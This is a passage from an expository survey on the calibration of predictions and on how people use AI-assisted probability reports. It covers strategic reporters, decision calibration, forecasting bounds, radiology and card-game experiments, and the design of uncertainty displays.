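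The usual remedy is to group similar predictions. With T cases and about T^(1/3) groups, the measurement error shrinks like T^(−1/3). Bairaktari and colleagues reach a rate close to T^(−1/2), and prove that no measure with the same guarantee can do much better. They randomly round each prediction up or down to a grid, and choose the spacing so that the rounding error is about as large as the calibration error. The guarantee holds for every decision-maker, whatever their payoffs, but only if they round the predictions in the same way before acting on them. This seems a minor requirement, since few people would act differently on 61.3% and 61.4%.

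### What a reporter can do with a small error

Since small errors are hard to rule out, Feng and Tang study what a self-interested reporter would do if allowed to make them. In their model, the reporter can choose any predictions whose ECE stays within a fixed limit, and the reader takes every prediction at face value.

Suppose the broker has a budget of 0.01. It can then add 40% of the 0.4 group to the applicants labelled 67%, compared with 25% without the budget. The label now covers 60% of all applicants, and 65% of those repay, which is 1.67 percentage points below the label. Multiplying this gap by the 60% share gives 0.01, the whole budget. Lender B loses an average of 0.05 per loan, or 0.03 per applicant.

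| ECE budget | Applicants who get a loan | Share of them who repay | Lender B's gain per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.25% | 66.7% | 0 |
| 0.01 | 60% | 65% | −0.03 |
| 0.05 | 75% | 60% | −0.15 |
| 0.17 | 100% | 50% | −0.50 |

B's loss is three times the budget. To catch the broker at a budget of 0.01, B would have to distinguish a repayment rate of 65% from one of 66.7%, a difference that reaches two standard errors only after about 3,300 loans.

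Feng and Tang prove that when a reporter's payoff depends only on what the reader does, some optimal rule overstates predictions at the top of the scale, understates them at the bottom and reports them exactly in between. Any of these three ranges may be empty. The broker's rule, for example, has no understated range, because the broker gains nothing from making a weak applicant look worse. A financial adviser who earns a commission whenever a client buys or sells, but nothing when the client waits, would exaggerate at both ends.

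Shifting a prediction by one point uses the same budget anywhere on the scale, so the reporter shifts predictions where doing so raises its payoff most. Under the optimal rule, the reporter's payoffs from the predictions it issues lie on a convex curve that is steepest at its two ends.

Feng and Tang suggest that this may explain why neural networks are often overconfident, if one treats a network's training loss as the reporter's payoff. The comparison is loose, because the theorem assumes a payoff that doesn't depend on what actually happens, and a training loss does. They acknowledge this and conjecture that the result extends further.

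A larger budget for calibration error can help the reader. In one example, an outcome is certain in a quarter of cases and has a probability of 0.85 in another half. A reporter who must be exactly calibrated merges the two groups under the label 0.9, because this is the lowest prediction that leads to an action the reporter likes. With a budget of 0.05, the reporter can label the 0.85 group as 0.9 on its own and report the certain cases as 1. The reader can then take a very profitable action that only certainty justifies, and both sides gain. If the budget rises further, the reporter starts to put uncertain cases under the label 1, and the reader's losses are unlimited.

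In all these examples the reader believes the numbers. If lender B knew about the budget and the broker's fee, it would realize that "67%" meant 65% and refuse. Readers who learn from results can also be exploited. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) considers a reader who responds to each forecast with whatever action has earned the most so far after that forecast. Such a reader reacts late when a forecast's meaning changes. In one example, a reporter who must stay calibrated earns at most 2 per round, while one who exploits the delay earns about 2.22 in the first phase and more than 2 overall.

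### One model for many decision-makers

A bureau that sells predictions to hundreds of lenders doesn't know their payoffs. Calibration would serve all of them, but it can require a lot of data, so computer scientists have looked for guarantees that need less and still cover every lender.

Full calibration takes too much data to check easily when there are more than two outcomes. A model that diagnoses skin lesions gives a probability for each possible disease, and full calibration requires the whole list to match the frequencies among patients who receive that same list. If the model rounds every probability to the nearest tenth, there are 11 possible lists for two diseases and 8,008 for seven. For twenty diseases there are about 20 million, and nobody has enough patients to check them all.

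Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, observe that a doctor who chooses among three treatments sorts all these lists into only three sets. They call a model decision-calibrated for a class of loss functions if

average loss according to the predictions = average true loss

for every loss function in the class and every decision rule that is optimal for some member of it. This makes two promises to a doctor whose losses belong to the class. None of the other rules would serve the doctor better, and the doctor can work out the average loss in advance.

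The second promise, that the expected payoff is accurate, matters even when every decision is right. In Hu and Wu's example with predictions of 0.4 and 0.6, lender A always makes the right choice but expects to gain 0.2 on each loan and actually gains 0.6. A bank that sets aside capital for its losses needs its expected gain to be accurate.

When decision-makers have a limited number of actions, the amount of data needed for decision calibration grows only polynomially with the number of outcomes. However, *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient even with just two actions. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) adds that the data efficiency is lost for risk-averse decision-makers, such as investors who weigh extreme losses more heavily, and looks for a version of decision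 calibration that preserves it. Zhao and colleagues also warn that the guarantees hold on average over a population, not for any individual patient.

### Forecasts against an adversary

Other results do not require the future to resemble the past. A forecaster announces a probability of rain every day for T days, and an adversary chooses whether it rains. The adversary knows the forecaster's method and all past forecasts but not today's. If the method were not random, the adversary could work out today's forecast and make it rain whenever the forecast was 50% or less and stay dry otherwise, which would keep the ECE at 1/2 or more. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who randomizes can become calibrated. Their bound on the total calibration error, which is T times the ECE, grows like T^(2/3).

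Nobody improved this exponent for more than two decades, until Dagan and colleagues lowered it by an unspecified amount. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*, gave the first explicit figure, 0.6629. Both proofs use a game on a board whose cells represent ranges of forecasts. A plus or minus in a cell records whether forecasts in that range have been too low or too high. One player points to an empty cell. The other fills it with a sign and may erase minuses to its left and pluses to its right. The erased signs represent errors that later forecasts can cancel. A strategy that leaves few signs on the board gives forecasts with little calibration error.

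Over a million days, the new exponent lowers the bound by only about 5%, if the constants are equal. No method can get the exponent below 0.54389, according to *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (2026), so calibration error must grow faster than the √T typical of other online learning problems.

Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, reach √T with a weaker guarantee. They measure a decision-maker's regret, which is the payoff lost relative to a benchmark, here a forecaster who announces the overall frequency of rain every day. Anyone who trusts U-calibrated forecasts does at least about as well as they would with that constant forecast, whatever their payoffs. Doing well on one standard accuracy score, such as the average squared error, doesn't guarantee this for everyone.

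This guarantee is modest, as another of Hu and Wu's examples shows. A forecaster says 1/4 on half of the days, when the event never happens, and 3/4 on the other half, when it always does. These forecasts have no U-calibration error. Suppose the event is repayment, and a lender can make a small loan, which gains 1 if repaid and loses 1 if not, or a large one, which gains 3 or loses 9. The small loan looks better at a probability of 3/4, and neither is worth making at 1/4, so the lender earns an average of 0.5 per applicant. With a constant forecast of 1/2, it would earn 0. But it would have earned 1.5 by making large loans to the applicants who always repay.

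Swap regret measures this kind of mistake. It is the most a decision-maker could have gained by replacing each action with another throughout, such as making a large loan every time they made a small one. Roth and Shi (2024), in *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents*, showed that forecasts can keep swap regret low for every decision-maker without being fully calibrated. A lender with one threshold treats all forecasts above it alike, and in general the forecasts that lead to the same action form an interval. The forecaster therefore only has to be right on average over every interval, so errors within an interval can cancel. Roth and Shi's bound grows like √T, up to logarithmic factors, and in proportion to the number of actions. Hu and Wu removed the dependence on the number of actions and extended the guarantee to their calibration decision loss.

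| Guarantee | Promise to a reader who trusts every forecast | Best bound on the total over T rounds |
|---|---|---|
| U-calibration | About as good as knowing the overall frequency | √T |
| Low swap regret | No action that the reader should have replaced throughout | √T log T |
| Calibration | Every forecast matches its frequency | T^0.6629 |

The bounds leave out constant factors, and the logarithm is large enough to matter. At a million rounds, √T log T is about 13,800, while T^0.6629 is about 9,500. Unless the constants are favourable, aiming at swap regret has an advantage only in longer runs.

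Many decisions depend on more than one unknown quantity. A commuter, for example, may want forecasts of the delays on two roads. The forecasts that lead to the same choice then form a polygon instead of an interval. Rivkin, Deo-Campo Vuong and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret*, cut these polygons into triangles and make forecasts that are right on average over every triangle. For a reader with k actions, swap regret over T rounds then grows like √(kT), ignoring logarithms, and the computing time is reasonable. Roth and Shi's method for two quantities had a bound of k T^(5/8) and needed computing time exponential in T. For d quantities, Rivkin and colleagues achieve d√(kT), but their forecaster must know an upper bound on k and needs far more computing time. They also show that a bound independent of k would imply a breakthrough on calibration itself,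 so the dependence on k is probably unavoidable.

A forecaster who knew the overall frequency in advance could meet all three guarantees in the table by announcing it every day. The guarantees protect a reader from being misled, but they don't make the forecasts informative. A reporter can therefore meet them while pursuing its own interests. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025) studies a reporter whose predictions must be decision-calibrated and gives a method for finding the predictions that serve the reporter best.

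### When the decision-maker has private information

The face-value guarantee assumes that the decision-maker knows nothing about a case except the prediction. A loan officer who has interviewed the applicant knows more, and this can make calibrated predictions harder to use. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove that the best policy may require the officer to trust a less confident prediction more than a more confident one.

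For example, suppose a calibrated model gives half of all applicants a 40% chance of repaying and the other half a 60% chance. Half of each group makes a good impression in the interview. The interview reveals a lot about people in the 40% group, who have short credit histories, but little about people in the 60% group that the model hasn't already taken into account.

| Model's prediction | Repay after a bad interview | Repay after a good interview |
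|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5% | 75% |
| 60% | 55% | 65% |

An officer with lender B's payoffs should lend only when the probability of repayment is at least 67%. After a good interview, the officer should therefore lend to applicants with a prediction of 40% and refuse those with 60%. This rule earns 0.0625 per applicant, but few people would discover it, and fewer would be comfortable defending it. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a decision-maker rational if more confidence, whether the model's or their own, never makes them less willing to act. The best policy for a rational officer here is to lend after every good interview, which earns 0.05 and doesn't require the model.

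This is an unusual use of the word "rational". Someone who knew the four repayment rates and applied Bayes' rule would adopt the odd policy at once. But an officer who sees only the two confidence levels must learn the rates from experience and will probably start by assuming that higher numbers are better.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose a condition that makes this assumption correct. A model is aligned with a person if the true frequency of the outcome never falls when both the model's confidence and the person's own confidence rise or stay the same. With perfect alignment, some policy that is rational in their sense is also optimal. If the frequency sometimes falls, but never by more than α, the loss is at most α times a number that depends on the payoffs, which is 4 for lender B. In the table, the frequency falls from 75% to 65%, so the bound is 0.4 per applicant, while the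 actual loss is 0.0125. The bound describes the worst case and gives little indication of the usual loss from misalignment.

One way to achieve alignment is to calibrate the model separately for each level of the person's confidence. The officer would record an impression first, and the model would then report 5%, 55%, 65% or 75%. The officer could again take that number at face value, because it already includes the impression.

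Alignment also makes it easier to learn from experience. An officer with four levels of confidence and a model that reports whole percentages would otherwise have to learn what to do in about 400 combinations. Alignment reduces this to learning four thresholds, one for each level of confidence. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) proves that, under alignment, the regret of a good learner does not depend on how many different values the model can report. On data from two earlier experiments with people, an algorithm that assumed perfect alignment could do better than one that didn't, even though the alignment was imperfect.

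### The card-game experiment

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested the idea on 703 people with a card game. In each of 24 rounds, a participant saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile was red or black. The participant also stated how confident they were, then saw an AI's probability of red and could revise the guess. A correct final guess won a point, a wrong one lost a point, and each point at the end was worth £0.12.

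Three groups of about 100 people played a card game with the same perfectly calibrated AI, which reported the probability that a card was red. For each probability it reported, one pile had a higher share of red cards and another had a lower share by the same amount. The groups differed in which cards they saw from the pile. The first group saw a fair sample. The second saw a sample that exaggerated the difference between the pile and the AI's number. The third saw a sample that reversed this difference, so people tended to see few red cards when the pile held more than the AI's number implied, and their confidence conflicted with the AI's. The true frequency of red could fall even as both the person's and the AI's confidence in red rose. The largest such fall was 0.20 in the third group, compared with 0.06 in the first and 0.10 in the second.

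People whose first guess had been wrong ended on the best guess for the pile more often in the two better-aligned groups than in the misaligned one. The difference was at least 15 percentage points, and the statistical evidence for it was very strong. The AI was equally well calibrated in all three groups, so calibration alone can't explain how useful it was.

But the three groups also differed in the quality of their own information, because some of them had seen misleading cards in the game. The researchers allowed for this by separating people by whether their first guess was right. Even so, a wrong first guess may have come from an easy pile in one group and a difficult one in another.

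A fourth group provides a cleaner test. Its members saw cards that were misleading in the same way as the misaligned group's, but the researchers had adjusted the AI's numbers using the stated confidence of 302 other participants. This reduced the largest fall from 0.20 to 0.12. The share of best final guesses rose by about 0.02 both for people who had started out right, where the evidence was very strong, and for those who had started out wrong, where it was weak. The benefit was small in this comparison, which matters more to a designer because a designer can change the numbers that a model reports but usually not what people already know.

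## How well people use a report

A lender may earn little from a report because it contains little useful information or because the lender uses it badly. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) separates these two causes by comparing people's payoffs with those of an imaginary decision-maker who reasons perfectly.

### Between the baseline and the benchmark

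The baseline is the most a perfect reasoner could earn on average without the report, and the benchmark is the most they could earn with it. The difference between them is the value of the information. Lender B earns 0 without a report and at most 0.10 per applicant with the exact probabilities, so the information is worth 0.10 per applicant.

Suppose B's loan officer reads these probabilities off a crowded chart, states each applicant's chance of repaying, and lends when the stated chance is at least two thirds. Out of 100 applicants, 25 come from each group.

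| Officer's stated chance | Applicants | Share who repay | B's gain per loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 from the 0.8 group, 5 from the 0.6 group | 76% | 0.28 |
| 70% | 5 from the 0.8 group, 20 from the 0.6 group | 64% | −0.08 |
| 30% | All 50 from the two worse groups | 30% | −1.10 |

The officer makes 50 loans and earns 0.05 per applicant, half of the 0.10 that the information is worth. To explain the shortfall, Wu and colleagues would calculate what a perfect reasoner could earn from the officer's statements alone, knowing how often each one comes true. That reasoner would lend only after "80%" and earn 0.07. The drop from 0.10 to 0.07 is belief loss, which occurs because the officer mixed up some applicants and nobody can separate them using the statements. The drop from 0.07 to 0.05 is optimization loss, which occurs because the officer told the "70%" applicants apart from the better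 ones but overestimated their chance of repaying and lent to them. A clearer chart might reduce the belief loss, while a note of how often the officer's past "70%" applicants repaid would address the optimization loss.

A researcher who records only loans and refusals can't make this split. The 50 loans have a 70% repayment rate and the 50 refusals 30%, so a perfect reasoner who saw only these choices would repeat them and earn 0.05. The whole shortfall would then look like belief loss. Wu and colleagues therefore suggest asking people for their beliefs or giving them more than two options.

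A report can also leave out useful information, as when "above or below 50%" cost B half its profit. In an example from Wu and colleagues, somebody must decide whether to salt a car park, which is worthwhile if the chance of frost exceeds 10%. The expected low is always 5°C, but the chance of frost ranges from under 1% to 16%, depending on how uncertain the forecast is, so a display that gives only the expected temperature doesn't help with the decision.

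Wu and colleagues applied the method to an experiment by Kale and colleagues, in which participants looked at graphs and decided whether to pay for a new player in a fantasy sports team. Their decisions earned nearly as much as the benchmark. Decisions based on the probabilities they stated would have been worse, but the difference was much smaller when Wu and colleagues replaced each probability with the frequency it corresponded to. The participants had taken in much of the information but had trouble expressing it as the probability the researchers asked for.

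An impressive result can look ordinary when compared with how well people could do without the report. Fernandes and colleagues tested displays of bus arrival times and reported that, with one of them, about 80% of decisions earned more than 90% of the best possible payoff. Wu and colleagues calculated that always leaving at the same well-chosen time, without a display, would have earned 90% to 96% of it. Over the whole experiment, the displays could raise a perfect reasoner's pay by less than 30 cents, so participants had little reason to study them.

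### When is a decision biased?

A reader's payoff may fall below the benchmark because the researchers didn't provide enough information to work out the best decision. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can call people's decisions biased only if the participants could in principle have worked out the best decision from what the researchers told them. Participants need to know the possible actions and states, the score for each combination, and either the probability of each state or enough information to derive it with Bayes' rule. The researchers must then judge the decisions by the scores they announced, and compare them with the best choice given the information, not with what happened afterwards. In the umbrella example, somebody who carries an umbrella when the chance of rain is 40%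 has chosen correctly even if the day stays dry.

Suppose researchers show "above 50%" to people with B's payoffs but don't tell them how many applicants repay overall. Repayers get this report 7/3 times as often as defaulters. A participant who assumes that half of all applicants repay will put the chance of repayment at 70% and lend, while one who assumes that 30% repay will put it at 50% and refuse. Both have reasoned correctly, but researchers who assumed that half repay would record the refusal as a failure to respond to the report.

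Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. The task had a right answer in 39 of them, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of those 39 gave participants enough information to find the best decision in at least one condition. The other 29 can still show that a display raised or lowered accuracy, but they don't establish that anybody reasoned badly.

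When an experiment does meet the conditions, participants may still fall short because they start from the wrong prior, misread the display, update incorrectly, or choose the wrong action for the belief they reach. Hullman and colleagues add that participants may also have misunderstood the task, and that this is hard to rule out.

### Information left unused

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, use the perfect reasoner to measure what a person, a model or a pair of them failed to use. They assume that any information people use must leave a trace in their decisions. Let R(D) be what a perfect reasoner could earn from a record of the decisions D, and R(D, V) what they could earn from the same record together with some further information V. The unused value of V is

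R(D, V) − R(D).

For B's officer, the statements alone are worth 0.07, and adding the model's exact probabilities raises this to 0.10, so 0.03 went unused. A difference near zero can mean either that the person already used V or that V was never useful. If D is instead the model's predictions and V the person's judgments, the measure shows what the person could add.

Guo and colleagues applied the measure to an experiment in which more than 5,500 people judged whether videos were genuine or fake. They counted all the information in seven hand-labelled features of the videos, the people's judgments and a model's predictions as available. The model's predictions contained about 65% of the available value and the people's own judgments about 15%. After people saw the model's predictions, their judgments contained about 30%, less than half as much as the predictions alone. A flickering face was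 one clue that the model used well and people used badly. In an earlier analysis of the same data, Guo and colleagues found that showing people the model's prediction narrowed this gap, but much of it remained.

To test whether the measure can help in choosing a model, Guo and colleagues asked 421 people to guess the prices of 12 houses, first alone and then with a model's prediction. Two models were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%, but one had more unused value because the researchers had relabelled two of its features so that people couldn't interpret them. This model reduced people's average error by 6.2 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for the other, and the intervals overlapped. When the screen highlighted the features through which the model added most to what people already knew, the reductions were 6.9 and 5.3 points. Highlighting therefore seems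 to help only when a model's predictions add to what people already know, though the researchers had built that advantage into the experiment.

### Giving evidence the wrong weight

These measures show how much information people lose, but not what they do with it instead. In 1980, the economist David Grether proposed a simple description, which adds one exponent to the prior odds in Bayes' rule and another to the likelihood ratio:

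posterior odds = (prior odds)^b × (likelihood ratio)^a.

Both exponents are 1 for someone who follows Bayes' rule. If a is below 1, the person gives the new evidence too little weight, and if it is above 1, too much. If b is below 1, the person gives the prior too little weight. Suppose a lender whose prior is 50% reads "above 50%", which has a likelihood ratio of 7/3. The correct posterior is 70%. With a = 0.5 the lender reaches 60%, and with a = 2, 84%. A lender who should start from 30% but ignores the prior (b = 0) reaches 70% instead of 50%.

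A large experiment found a pattern that Grether's formula doesn't fit. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, showed each of 377 people 160 photographs of faces. For each face, participants stated the probability that the person was over 21, saw an AI's verdict of "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", and could then revise their answer. This produced 60,252 pairs of beliefs. People revised their answers most when the verdict contradicted a belief they were nearly sure of, and on average hardly at all when it agreed with a confident belief. After "more likely over 21", those who had already given a probability above about 62% tended to keep their answer.

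Under Grether's formula, by contrast, with both exponents at 1 and a likelihood ratio of 7/3, a person who starts at 50% moves up by 20 percentage points, while a person who starts at 5% moves up by 6. Kovach and colleagues found that two other rules predicted average beliefs better. Under one of them, people keep their belief if it already agrees with the verdict, and otherwise move part of the way to the nearest belief that does.

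This behaviour is not necessarily a mistake. Nobody told the participants what share of the faces was over 21, and half of them weren't told how accurate the AI was either, so the study doesn't meet Hullman and colleagues' conditions. Someone who was nearly sure might reasonably conclude, when the AI disagreed, that they had misjudged the photograph. The AI also gave its verdict without a probability, and people may respond differently when one is stated.

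### Counting the same scan twice

People can weigh each piece of evidence correctly and still go wrong by treating two pieces as independent when they aren't. Economists call this correlation neglect, and Enke and Zimmermann demonstrated it in laboratory experiments. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two sources are independent. A disease affects one patient in 1,000, and a doctor and a model each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. One flag raises the probability of disease to 6.5%, but two independent flags raise it to 83%.

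Now suppose that the doctor and the model read the same scan. In half of all cases, the model reacts to exactly the same shadows as the doctor, so the two always agree. In the other half, their errors are independent. Each still flags 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. Among a million patients, 1,000 are sick, and both flag 595 of them:

1,000 × (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.70²) = 595.

By the same calculation, about 5,045 of the 999,000 healthy patients are flagged twice. The probability of disease after two flags is therefore 595/5,640, or 10.5%.

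A doctor who takes the flags as independent evidence puts the probability of disease at 83%. If treatment is worthwhile only above 50%, this doctor would have treated nobody without the model, because a single flag implies a probability of 6.5%. With the model, the doctor treats 5,640 people, of whom 5,045 are healthy. A doctor who allowed for the overlap would still treat nobody. The model gives information about the disease, but showing it to a doctor who double-counts does harm. Blackwell's theorem rules out such harm for someone who reasons correctly.

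### The radiology experiment

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known field test of these errors, reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 227 professional radiologists through companies that provide remote diagnosis, and had them assess chest X-rays of past patients. The radiologists always saw the X-ray and, depending on the experimental condition, also saw a model's probability for each possible disease, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history included vital signs, laboratory results and the treating doctor's reasons for ordering the X-ray, none of which the model had. In part of the experiment, the same radiologist assessed the same patient under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart, which let the researchers compare the radiologist's beliefs with and without the model.

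Few chest diseases have a definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy by agreement with the combined opinion of five experienced specialists. By this standard, the model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Even so, seeing its predictions didn't improve the radiologists' assessments on average, whereas seeing the clinical history did.

The radiologists did use the model's predictions, moving their stated probabilities towards them. In the latest version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) report that the predictions improved assessments when the model was very confident and worsened them when it was uncertain. The predictions also improved the assessments of radiologists who were unsure and worsened those of radiologists who were confident, and these gains and losses cancelled out.

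Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of Grether's formula to these data. In the model that fits best, radiologists give the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own information, and they treat the two as independent although both come from the same X-ray.

The first error, underweighting the prediction, can't explain the harm. A radiologist who makes only this error, like Whitmeyer's lender who under-responds, ends up with a belief between their original one and the correct one. If the new belief crosses the decision threshold, the correct belief does too, so the changed decision is right given the evidence. By contrast, Agarwal and colleagues prove that ignoring the dependence can make the AI's help harmful for some combinations of evidence.

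They therefore asked who should handle each case. Software would use the AI's prediction to assign the case to the AI alone, to a radiologist who doesn't see the prediction, or to one who does. Considering both accuracy and the cost of radiologists' time, they found that most cases should go to the AI alone or to the radiologist alone. Many more would go to a radiologist with the AI's prediction if radiologists combined the evidence correctly.

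These results come from one older image classifier and from a setting in which the radiologists had little chance to get used to it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examines AI used in clinical practice to detect blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists' disagreements with the AI fell sharply at first and then levelled off. They may have learned when to trust it or stopped questioning it, and the trend alone isn't enough to tell which.

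### How much does the model share with its reader?

Amin and colleagues work out how the harm from double-counting depends on the overlap between the person's information and the AI's. In their model, each has a set of equally informative clues about some quantity and reports the average as an estimate. The overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person knows how reliable the AI is but wrongly treats its estimate as independent of their own.

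Suppose a doctor's 12 clues reduce the average squared error from 1 to 0.50 and include two thirds of the AI's clues. The table gives the average squared error under Amin and colleagues' formulas.

| AI's clues (shared) | AI alone | Doctor with AI, overlap ignored | Doctor with AI, best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (2) | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 12 (8) | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| 15 (10) | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |

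The weak AI makes the doctor slightly worse, because the doctor counts two clues twice and gains only one new clue. When the AI has 12 clues, the doctor with the AI does better than either alone. When it has 15, it still helps the doctor, but the AI alone does better than the two together. With this much overlap between their clues, the AI starts to help once it has more than 8 clues, and it should decide alone once it has more than about 13.

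An AI that shares less than half of its clues with the person always helps. In this example, if the overlap is above three quarters, the doctor with the AI never does better than both the doctor alone and the AI alone. Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually becomes the better choice as AI improves, unless people learn to use it better. Their model makes this conclusion almost inevitable, because an AI whose overlap stays at two thirds will have all 12 of the doctor's clues by the time it has 18. Even a doctor who used the AI perfectly would then have nothing to add. The conclusion matters less where people have information that the AI can't get, as the radiologists did with the clinical history.

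The same formulas suggest that underweighting, the other error in the radiology data, may sometimes be useful because it partly offsets double-counting. If the doctor gave the 3-clue AI half its proper weight, the error would be 0.494, compared with 0.510 at full weight and 0.500 without the AI. A training course that taught doctors to trust the AI more, without explaining how its information overlaps with theirs, could therefore make their decisions worse. Amin and colleagues would instead train the AI to predict what people miss, which reduces the overlap. They leave measuring the overlap in real settings to future work.

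Earlier experiments are consistent with the table's last row. According to *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 studies in 2024 and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two did better alone. This comparison is demanding because an AI can help a person a lot and still do better without them. The models in those studies were weaker than today's. A stronger model should help the person more, but in the table the model's own error falls faster than the assisted doctor's, so better models may not close the gap.

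### Facts chosen for the reader

Software can also highlight a few facts about a case instead of giving a prediction, so that readers can combine them with facts only they know. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting* calls readers naive if they take the highlighted facts at face value and sophisticated if they consider why the software chose them.

Suppose lender B can see only one of two facts about each applicant, income or credit history. Each is good for half of all applicants, independently of the other. Applicants repay with probability 0.9 if both are good, 0.5 if only one is, and 0.1 if neither is. A naive lender who sees one good fact assumes the other is equally likely to be good or bad, estimates a 0.7 probability of repayment, and lends. If the fact is bad, the lender estimates 0.3 and refuses.

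| Which fact the software shows | Naive lender's gain per applicant | Sophisticated lender's gain |
|---|---|---|
| A good one whenever there is one | −0.075 | 0 |
| A good one only if both are good | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Income if both are good, otherwise history | 0.05 | 0.175 |

Under the first rule, the screen shows a favorable fact about three quarters of applicants, but only 63% of those applicants repay. A sophisticated lender works this out and refuses to lend to them. The naive lender makes the loans, as a broker would want, and loses money even though every fact on the screen is true.

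Under the second rule, both lenders earn 0.175, as much as they would if they saw both facts. The naive lender still wrongly believes that applicants with a good fact repay 70% of the time, when they actually repay 90% of the time, but makes the right decision. The third rule turns the choice of fact into a code. A lender who knows the code reads "credit history" as "refuse", whatever the history is, while a naive lender sees a good history and lends to applicants with a poor income.

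*Algorithmic Feature Highlighting* proves that a selection designed for sophisticated readers can serve naive ones arbitrarily badly. Finding the best selection for sophisticated readers is also computationally intractable in general, whereas a computer can efficiently find the best one for naive readers if the number of facts to show is fixed. The paper therefore recommends designing for naive readers, although sophisticated readers may then do much worse than they would with the best selection for them.

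Its main illustration uses data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul. Choosing up to ten facts to suit each home reduced a simulated naive reader's loss by more than half compared with showing the same ten facts for every home. It also did better than showing all 43 facts. More facts can hurt in this model because some true facts push the reader's guess in the wrong direction, and the software, which has complete information about the case, can leave them out. Such facts would be harder to identify if the software's own answer were uncertain. Because the readers were simulated, the exercise doesn't show how many real people ask why a fact is on the screen.

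## Intervals, prediction sets and words of confidence

After deciding what to disclose, an analyst must still choose its form. A trial's result can appear as an interval, a row of dots or the word "significant", and a diagnosis can appear as a probability, a list of possibilities or a hedged sentence. Readers often can't work out one form from another, even when a perfect reasoner could, and their choices then depend on which form they see.

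### Averages and individuals

Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020), in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, asked online participants to imagine a contest against an equally skilled opponent. Each player slides a boulder across ice, and the longer slide wins 250 "Ice Dollars". An ordinary boulder slides 100 metres on average, and participants could rent one that averages 104 metres. The standard deviation is 15.3 metres for both boulders.

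The researchers simulated 1,000 slides of each boulder. The standard error of each average is 15.3/√1000, or about 0.5 metres, so a 95% confidence interval for the better boulder's average runs from roughly 103 to 105 metres. A 95% prediction interval, which should contain 95% of individual slides, runs from 74 to 134 metres. More data would narrow the confidence interval but barely change the width of the prediction interval. On a graph, the two boulders' confidence intervals lie far apart, while their prediction intervals almost coincide. The better boulder beats the ordinary one 57% of the time, so it is worth 250 × (0.57 − 0.50) = 17.5 Ice Dollars to someone who cares only about average winnings.

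| What participants saw | Average offer for the better boulder | Judged chance of winning with it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence intervals | 80 | 86% |
| Prediction intervals | 50 | 67% |
| Correct answer | 17.5 | 57% |

Anyone who knows the sample size can multiply the short error bars by √1000, about 32, to get the long ones. By Blackwell's theorem, neither graph is therefore more informative than the other, but few people will do this calculation while looking at a chart. When the caption gave both intervals, the gap between the two groups' offers fell only from 30 to 18.

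In a second experiment, Hofman and colleagues added two displays. One showed the confidence intervals on an axis stretched to cover the range of individual slides, and the other was an animation with each frame showing one random slide of each boulder. Average offers were 88 with ordinary confidence intervals, 70 with the stretched axis, 52 with prediction intervals and 49 with the animation. Participants also placed 100 balls on a scale to show where they expected 100 slides to end. People who had seen confidence intervals got the averages about right but placed the balls too close together, apparently mistaking the uncertainty about the average for the variation between slides.

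For some participants, the better boulder had an advantage of 16 metres, which made it worth 65. Those who saw prediction intervals or the animation offered close to that. Their accuracy may be partly luck, since people who saw the same two displays offered about 50 for a boulder worth 17.5. The offer slider also started at 250, which may have raised every offer, though it can't explain the differences between displays.

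The variation between slides matters because the prize is all-or-nothing. If every extra metre earned a dollar, the better boulder would be worth about 4 dollars however much the slides varied, and the confidence interval would be the more useful report.

Experts can also greatly overestimate a treatment's effect when they see only the uncertainty about the average outcome. *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* (Zhang, Heck and colleagues, 2023) reports three preregistered experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and tenure-track faculty. Participants saw a finding with the uncertainty about the average, the variation in outcomes, or both. Showing both gave people a more accurate view without changing their other impressions of the findings on average, so it is an easy improvement to recommend.

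Error bars are also ambiguous. Hofman and colleagues cite a review of 2012 *Nature Methods* articles. In those articles, 49% of error bars showed standard errors, 42% showed standard deviations, and 5% had no explanation.

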